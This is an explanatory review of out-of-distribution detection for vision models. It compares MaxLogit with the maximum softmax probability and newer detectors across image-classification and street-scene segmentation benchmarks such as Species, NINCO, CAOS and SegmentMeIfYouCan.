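Models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K are hard to test because their training data covers so much. Fort and colleagues reported in 2021 that Vision Transformers, a type of network, distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 very well after such pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the model had already been trained on the supposedly new objects.

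They built Species to avoid this. It contains 714,379 photographs of 1,316 species from iNaturalist, a website where people share nature observations. They selected species that were not ImageNet-21K classes. Software removed low-quality images, and paid workers flagged others that were bad or irrelevant.

Both detectors did poorly. Across three networks, including a Vision Transformer, mean AUROC was between 53.7% and 54.7% for the MSP, barely above chance, and between 61.9% and 63.2% for MaxLogit. Microorganisms were fairly easy to detect, with MaxLogit scoring 81% to 85%, but detection of mammals was at or below chance on all three networks.

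The paper states that MaxLogit beat the MSP on every OOD test set, but its own figures include a few small exceptions. On mammals, MaxLogit's AUROC was 47.5% to the MSP's 47.6% with the Vision Transformer, and 46.3% to 48.1% with the MLP-Mixer. Neither detector was useful there, since guessing would give 50%. MaxLogit also lost by a point on the synthetic blobs used to test ImageNet classifiers.

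### Why familiar images get larger logits

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, also recommended the largest logit and offered an explanation of why it works. Apart from a constant, a logit is the dot product of the image's feature vector and the weight vector for a class. It is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Once the network classifies an image correctly, training can reduce the loss further by making the feature vector longer. For images that are difficult to classify, a long feature vector increases the loss from confident mistakes, so training keeps it shorter.

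They checked this by training a small network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracking its features for images of the other four. At first, all the feature vectors had similar lengths. During training, the vectors for known classes grew much more, and length alone became a good detector of unknown classes. The softmax hides much of this difference because probabilities level off near 1. With two classes, logits of 10 and 0 give a top probability of 99.995%, so doubling them hardly changes it.

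Changing the score mattered less than training a better classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, replacing the MSP with the largest logit raised the AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6%. Longer training, stronger data augmentation and other standard improvements then raised it to 83.0%. With the improved training, the MSP reached 82.7%.

Later evidence complicates the explanation based on feature length. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, point out that an earlier detector, PostMax, relied on unfamiliar images having longer features than familiar ones, the opposite of what Vaze and colleagues observed. They conclude that neither pattern holds consistently across networks and classes.

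Under Dietterich and Guyer's broader familiarity hypothesis, these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than to novelty itself. A blank wall gets low logits because it has no familiar features, but an unfamiliar animal with familiar fur and legs may get high ones. This fits the Species results, where microorganisms were much easier to detect than mammals.

Rabinowitz and colleagues add that the last layer discards useful evidence. For each class, it gives many features a weight near zero, so an unusual value in one of those features barely affects the logit. For one ImageNet class, the largest logit averaged 8.96 on familiar images and 8.14 on the unfamiliar images most easily mistaken for that class. Their detector, COSTARR, also compares the features, before and after weighting, with the average for the predicted class. It separated the two groups more clearly, with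 average scores of 0.65 and 0.37.

Other competing methods use the logits or features differently. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020, which uses the negative log-sum-exp of the logits as the anomaly score. With k classes, the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log k, so energy and MaxLogit often rank images similarly. ViM, published in 2022, measures the part of an image's features that falls outside the main directions of variation in the training data, and treats this measurement as the logit of an extra, unknown class.

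### Known objects in the test sets

Comparisons between these detectors are less reliable when the OOD images contain objects from the known classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several popular test sets for ImageNet-1K. It found ImageNet objects in 57.0% of the images from Species, 59.5% from a widely used selection of Places365 and 25.6% from Textures. Some of the categories overlapped. For example, ImageNet has a class for mushrooms, and Species has 202 kinds of fungi. In other images, the ImageNet object was in the background.

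This penalises good classifiers. In one image of a flying fox, a Vision Transformer recognised the oranges behind the animal with high confidence, so the test counted its answer as a missed anomaly. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which was counted as detecting the flying fox. The overlap probably lowered the original Species scores too, since ImageNet-21K includes the ImageNet-1K classes.

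Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO, from 5,879 images that they checked individually. More than half of its 64 classes came from Species. They tested MSP and MaxLogit on 26 classifiers, and MaxLogit had the higher AUROC on only six and tied on one. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, MaxLogit missed fewer OOD images than the MSP on 16 of the 26. (FPR95 instead fixes the share of OOD images caught.) The results varied greatly with the classifier, as one might expect, since the training loss doesn't determine the level of the MaxLogit score.

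NINCO also weakens the ICML paper's conclusion about Vision Transformers. A Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K reached an AUROC of 87.2% with the MSP, 92.5% with MaxLogit and 95.0% with the Mahalanobis distance. The Species experiment used only the MSP and MaxLogit, so it could not show how much useful information the features contained. But feature-based detectors also fail in odd ways. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis distance classified every plain black, white or grey image as familiar, while the MSP flagged them all as unfamiliar.

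### New classes without a change of style

Even a clean test set may differ from ImageNet in more than its classes. In a semantic shift, the input shows a new class, while in a covariate shift it shows a known class in a new style or condition. If the OOD photographs come from a different website, a detector may pick up differences in style and appear good at finding new classes.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to isolate the semantic shift. They took new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose creators had gathered its images in the same way as those of ImageNet-1K. They removed all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways, as well as any class broader or narrower than a known one. After checking the rest by hand, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes. The table gives average AUROCs over 13 networks, with OpenImage-O, a test set from another source,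 for comparison:

| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Classifier failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |

The newer detectors' advantage almost disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight alternatives that Yang and colleagues tested beat the MSP by more than 0.9 points. The OpenOOD v1.5 results for 1,000 classes are similar. MaxLogit beat the MSP by 4.4 points on far outliers but only 0.5 on near ones.

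MaxLogit was also more sensitive to style than the MSP. When Yang and colleagues compared sketches of known classes with ordinary photographs of new classes, MaxLogit gave the sketch the higher anomaly score 59% of the time, compared with 54% for the MSP.

In the last column of the table, an image counts as a problem if the classifier gets it wrong, whether or not its class is new. The MSP was best at detecting these images. MaxLogit ranked the new classes almost exactly as the MSP did, and its small gain in the middle column came from giving lower anomaly scores to ImageNet images that the classifier had mislabelled. The dog of uncertain breed is a likely example. Its low MSP is a false alarm if the goal is to find new classes, but it usefully warns someone who needs the right breed that the label may be wrong.

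Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, took their out-of-distribution images from ImageNet itself. They started with 2,597 validation images that a relabelling project had been unable to assign to any of the thousand classes. Their annotators agreed that 655 of these showed an identifiable object from outside the list. One example is a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Because the images come from ImageNet, a detector can't use a difference in source to identify them. They are also unusually hard to detect, since each had passed a human check when ImageNet's creators first collected it.

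The team tested eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with 21 detectors, including the MSP and MaxLogit. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, even the best combination of classifier and detector wrongly accepted 64.4% of the OOD images, so MSP and MaxLogit each missed at least that share. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance came first on six of the eight classifiers.

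## Unfamiliar objects in street scenes: the segmentation benchmark and its successors

A warning that a photograph contains something unfamiliar is of limited use to a self-driving car, because the right response to a sofa depends on whether it is in the lane or on the pavement. Driving systems therefore use a segmentation network, which gives each pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian, even when the pixel belongs to an unfamiliar object. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dog that the network labels as road, so the car doesn't stop. Anomaly segmentation gives each pixel an anomaly score, so the car can brake for the strange region or steer around it and still rely on the rest of the scene.

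### Pasted objects and rendered ones

Testing this requires pictures of strange objects in streets, with every pixel of those objects marked. Two datasets existed when Hendrycks, Mazeika and their coauthors began. Lost and Found contains real photographs of small hazards on German roads, taken with the same setup as Cityscapes, a widely used street-scene dataset. Fishyscapes combines relabelled Lost and Found photographs with Cityscapes scenes that have foreign objects pasted in.

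Hendrycks and colleagues objected to pasting unfamiliar objects into street scenes. A pasted object keeps the lighting of its original photograph, which may not match the street's, and it may have unnatural edges or face an odd way. Software for detecting doctored photographs can pick up such cues, so an anomaly detector could use them to find the object without recognising that it is unfamiliar. They also criticised Lost and Found because it allows methods to train on many of its hazards, leaving only nine objects that are new at test time, and because the hazards fill just 0.11% of the average image.

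Their own benchmark, Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS), has two parts. For one of them, StreetHazards, they inserted 250 3D object models into CARLA, a driving simulator, and re-rendered each scene with the object in it so that the lighting matches. StreetHazards has 5,125 training images, 1,031 validation images and 1,500 test images, and the inserted objects don't appear in the training images. They acknowledge in an appendix that the objects' sizes and positions may be unnatural, so rendering removes some but not all of the cues that reveal which objects were inserted.

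The second part, BDD-Anomaly, uses real photographs from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues kept every image with a motorcycle, train or bicycle out of the training set and treated those three classes as the anomalies. The 810 test images include snow, rain and night scenes, and anomalies make up 0.83% of the pixels.

### Six detectors on CAOS

MaxLogit was not among the segmentation detectors in the 2019 preprint. That version tested the MSP, dropout and an autoencoder, and found that smoothing the results with a conditional random field, which favours similar labels for neighbouring pixels, helped. It used MaxLogit only for images with several labels. The ICML version compares six detectors:

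| Detector | StreetHazards: FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR | BDD-Anomaly: FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 33.7 | 87.7 | 6.6 | 24.5 | 87.7 | 3.7 |
| Confidence branch | 68.4 | 65.7 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 85.6 | 3.9 |
| Background class | 69.0 | 58.6 | 4.5 | 40.1 | 69.7 | 1.1 |
| Dropout | 79.4 | 69.9 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 90.8 | 4.3 |
| Autoencoder | 91.7 | 66.1 | 2.2 | 74.1 | 64.0 | 0.7 |
| MaxLogit | 26.5 | 89.3 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 92.6 | 5.4 |

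All values are percentages. The confidence branch is DeVries and Taylor's method, which also did badly on Places365. The background detector uses the probability of a catch-all background class as its anomaly score. Dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions differ. The autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the image, and should rebuild unfamiliar regions badly. This approach works on brain scans and factory products, but street scenes vary much more in layout and lighting.

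MaxLogit came first on all six measures. The order of the other detectors differed greatly between the two halves of CAOS. Dropout, for example, had the second-best FPR95 on BDD-Anomaly but the second-worst on StreetHazards.

### False alarms at the edges of things

Many of the MSP's false alarms lie along the boundaries between familiar objects. Where a car meets the road, the network divides its probability between "car" and "road", so the MSP is low, as it was for the dog of uncertain breed. This happens along almost every outline in the picture.

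Hendrycks and colleagues explain MaxLogit's advantage here as a "hand-off". Moving from road to car, the road logit falls while the car logit rises to take its place, so the largest logit can stay fairly high throughout. With made-up logits for two classes:

| Pixel | Road logit | Car logit | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 10 | 2 | 0.9997 | 10 |
| Boundary of road and car | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 8 |
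| Unfamiliar object | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 |

The MSP gives the boundary pixel the highest anomaly score, while MaxLogit correctly gives the highest score to the unfamiliar object. But Jung and colleagues still found many boundary pixels among MaxLogit's false alarms when they set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels.

### Why 14% is still a lot

The AUPR of 5.4% suggests that the detector is not usable, even though its FPR95 of 14.0% on the same dataset sounds acceptable. The two measures differ so much because anomalous pixels are rare. If 0.83% of the 921,600 pixels in a 720 by 1280 image are anomalous, that makes about 7,650, and a detector with 95% recall finds about 7,270 of them. With a false-positive rate of 14%, it also flags about 128,000 ordinary pixels, so its precision is about 5%. For half of the flagged pixels to be anomalous, the false-positive rate would have to fall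 to about 0.8%.

This calculation is only illustrative, because Hendrycks and colleagues compute their measures for each image and then average them, and the share of anomalous pixels varies between images. Still, it shows why MaxLogit could beat every alternative in the paper yet be far from ready for use in a car, which would hardly move if it braked for every flagged patch.

### Standardized max logits

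Jung and colleagues found a further weakness in MaxLogit: the largest logit is typically higher for some classes than for others. In their network, pixels of an unfamiliar object that were classified as road could have larger maximum logits than pixels of a train. Any single threshold that flags those object pixels then flags the train pixels too.

Their remedy needs no retraining and no example outliers. They run the finished network over its training images and, for each class c, record the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the largest logit over all pixels that the network assigns to that class. For a new pixel with largest logit m and predicted class c, they compute:

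standardized max logit = (m − μ_c) / σ_c

The anomaly score is the negative of this standardized logit. Suppose the largest logit has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4 for road pixels, and a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2 for train pixels. A dog pixel labelled as road with a largest logit of 12 gets (12 − 20) / 4 = −2. A real train pixel with a largest logit of 10 gets (10 − 9) / 2 = 0.5. Plain MaxLogit would rank the train as more anomalous because 10 is less than 12, but after standardizing, the dog ranks as more anomalous.

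Two clean-up steps follow. Boundary suppression finds the pixels near a change of predicted class and replaces their scores with the average of neighbouring pixels outside the boundary zone. It works inward in four rounds, narrowing the zone each time. Dilated smoothing then averages each score with others spread over a wider area, to remove isolated odd pixels. These are the results on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which show real obstacles:

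| Score | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 92.0 | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| Standardized | 96.5 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Standardized, with boundary suppression | 96.8 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| Standardized, with both clean-up steps | 96.9 | 36.6 | 14.5 |

Standardizing accounts for nearly all of the drop in false alarms. The clean-up steps mainly raise the AUPR, and they depend on standardizing first. Applied to plain MaxLogit, they slightly worsened its AUPR and FPR95, probably because averaging mixes scores from classes with different scales.

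Jung and colleagues also measured how false alarms affect the labeling of ordinary street scenes. On Cityscapes, the network's labels had an average overlap with the true ones (mean intersection over union) of 80.3%. When they counted every pixel above the 95%-recall threshold as unknown, this fell to 26.2% with MaxLogit and 68.7% with the full standardized method. The extra computation raised processing time per image from about 61 to 75 milliseconds.

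The gain was smaller on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs of animals, rocks and other hazards in varied surroundings. FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 49.7%, but AUPR rose only from 24.4% to 25.8%. The class averages come from Cityscapes, so they may suit photographs from elsewhere less well than those in Lost and Found, which was shot with the same setup.

### The case against CAOS

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) made the strongest criticism of CAOS in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, which introduced a rival benchmark. They argued that simulated images are neither realistic nor representative of real situations, that BDD-Anomaly has only three kinds of anomaly, and that several of its labels are wrong, with ordinary objects marked as trains or bicycles. The CAOS test labels were also public, and there was no public leaderboard, so researchers could tune their methods to the test labels.

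They also criticised Lost and Found for counting children and bicycles, but not other people, as anomalies, even though the Cityscapes training data includes all of them.

Their replacement uses only real photographs and keeps the test labels secret. The anomaly track has 100 images from around the world with 26 types of object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 images with 31 types of object, all on the road, and detectors must find anything in the way, familiar or not. Chan and colleagues also score whole connected regions, because a detector can score well on pixels by finding one large object even if it misses several small ones.

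Chan and colleagues declined to test on BDD-Anomaly because motorcycles, trains and bicycles also appear in Cityscapes, on which most segmentation networks train. That makes it a bad test for those networks, but CAOS supplies its own training images without these objects. The complaint about variety is fair for the number of classes, but Chan and colleagues' own comparison of datasets lists 1,231 separate anomalous regions in BDD-Anomaly, in 810 scenes, compared with 262 regions in their anomaly track. Hendrycks and colleagues had defended the dataset by arguing that three classes can include many distinct objects.

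The two halves of CAOS were meant to make up for each other's limitations, with varied objects in the simulator and real photographs in BDD-Anomaly. They do so only partly, because no part of the benchmark has varied objects in real photographs. Bicycles and motorcycles are also ordinary traffic, so detecting them is weak evidence of how a detector would handle a fallen tree. The dropout results add to the doubt about relying on simulation. However, the main finding held in Jung and colleagues' tests with their main network, where MaxLogit beat the MSP on real obstacles, pasted objects and web photographs.

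The new benchmark was much harder for simple scores. On the anomaly track, the MSP had an FPR95 of 72.0% and an AUPR of 28.0%. Chan and colleagues did not test MaxLogit. The best of their first entries, maximized entropy, had an FPR95 of 15.0% and an AUPR of 85.5%. It essentially applies Outlier Exposure, an earlier idea of Hendrycks and Mazeika's, to pixels, with photographs from COCO as the outliers.

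### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved to these other benchmarks. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) compare their detector with earlier ones on SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes, but not on either half of CAOS. LARAD reached an AUPR of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track. On the obstacle track, two other detectors had the best figures in the comparison, MultiShiftSeg with an AUPR of 95.3% and OoDDINO with an FPR95 of 0.05%.

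Such low false-positive rates can keep precision high even though obstacles are rare. On the obstacle track, 0.12% of all pixels belong to obstacles and 39% to clear road, and the rest are not scored. At 95% recall, LARAD's false-positive rate of 0.07% would give a precision of about 81%, while the MSP's rate of 16.6% would give less than 2%.

MaxLogit can be compared with the leading methods on two of the other datasets:

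| Detector | RoadAnomaly: AUPR | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found: AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20.6 | 68.4 | 6.0 | 45.6 |
| MaxLogit | 24.4 | 64.9 | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| Standardized max logits | 25.8 | 49.7 | 36.6 | 14.5 |
| PixOOD | 96.4 | 4.3 | 93.6 | 0.5 |
| LARAD | 94.1 | 4.0 | 77.8 | 11.6 |

The first three rows come from Jung and colleagues and the last two from Mu and colleagues. The gap between them is very large, but it may also reflect differences in networks and training, not just scoring rules. Jung and colleagues used a convolutional network trained on Cityscapes. LARAD and PixOOD build on DINOv2, a much larger image model trained by self-supervision, and LARAD also trains on artificial anomalies. A fairer test of MaxLogit would use the same network as LARAD. The choice of network matters even among older ones. With ResNet-50, a smaller network, MaxLogit's FPR95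 on Lost and Found was 49.0%, worse than the MSP's 45.0%.

Published figures for the same method can also disagree. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists standardized max logits on Lost and Found with an AUPR of 22.7% and an FPR95 of 33.5%, far worse than the results first reported for the method. Small differences between leading methods therefore mean little unless the scores come from a common test server. No method leads on every benchmark. PixOOD, for example, leads on Lost and Found but has an FPR95 of 54.3% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track.

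The leading methods start from different networks than MaxLogit, and many of them also judge whole regions instead of single pixels. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the false alarms at object boundaries to pixel-by-pixel classification and describes Mask2Anomaly, which predicts a mask for each region, as one response.

LARAD still starts with a simple score, an MSP-style map of suspicious areas. A small added branch then processes only those areas and turns them into masks. Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors react to strange textures and so miss a traffic cone standing in the lane, which looks ordinary. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects in Cityscapes onto the road. This helps detect hazards, but it changes the task, because a misplaced cone is dangerous without being out-of-distribution in the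 sense of a new class. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost and Found to its reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated obstacles.

Pasted objects may still inflate a detector's scores. On the half of Fishyscapes with pasted objects, LARAD had an AUPR of 98.0% and an FPR95 of 0.04%, compared with 77.8% and 11.6% on the real obstacles. The size of the obstacles may explain much of the difference, but LARAD was also trained on objects inserted into photographs, so it could have learned some of the cues that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about.

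*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses no artificial anomalies. It takes features from two versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without retraining either. A separate density model estimates how probable the features at each location are under the known Cityscapes classes, and improbable features get a high anomaly score. SAM3, a general model for outlining objects, then divides the image into segments, and each segment gets the average score of its pixels. Finally, SAFe uses SAM3 to find the road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas the lowest score in the image.

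Delić and colleagues report the best results so far on the obstacle track. The last step of their method removes from the warning map anything SAM3 labels as road. This eliminates many false alarms, such as drawings on the road surface, but it would also remove an obstacle that SAM3 mistook for road. Mu and colleagues object that pipelines of this type are too slow for a car because they run several large models in sequence.

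Some cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Li and colleagues noted in 2025 that lidar had no dedicated benchmark for this task. *DriveOSS* (2026) provides one for lidar's 3D point clouds, with 19 known classes and an outlier class. Its combined evaluation of recognition and detection requires researchers to set the anomaly threshold on validation data and keep it fixed during testing. This is closer to real driving than FPR95, which sets the threshold using the anomalies that the detector is supposed to find.
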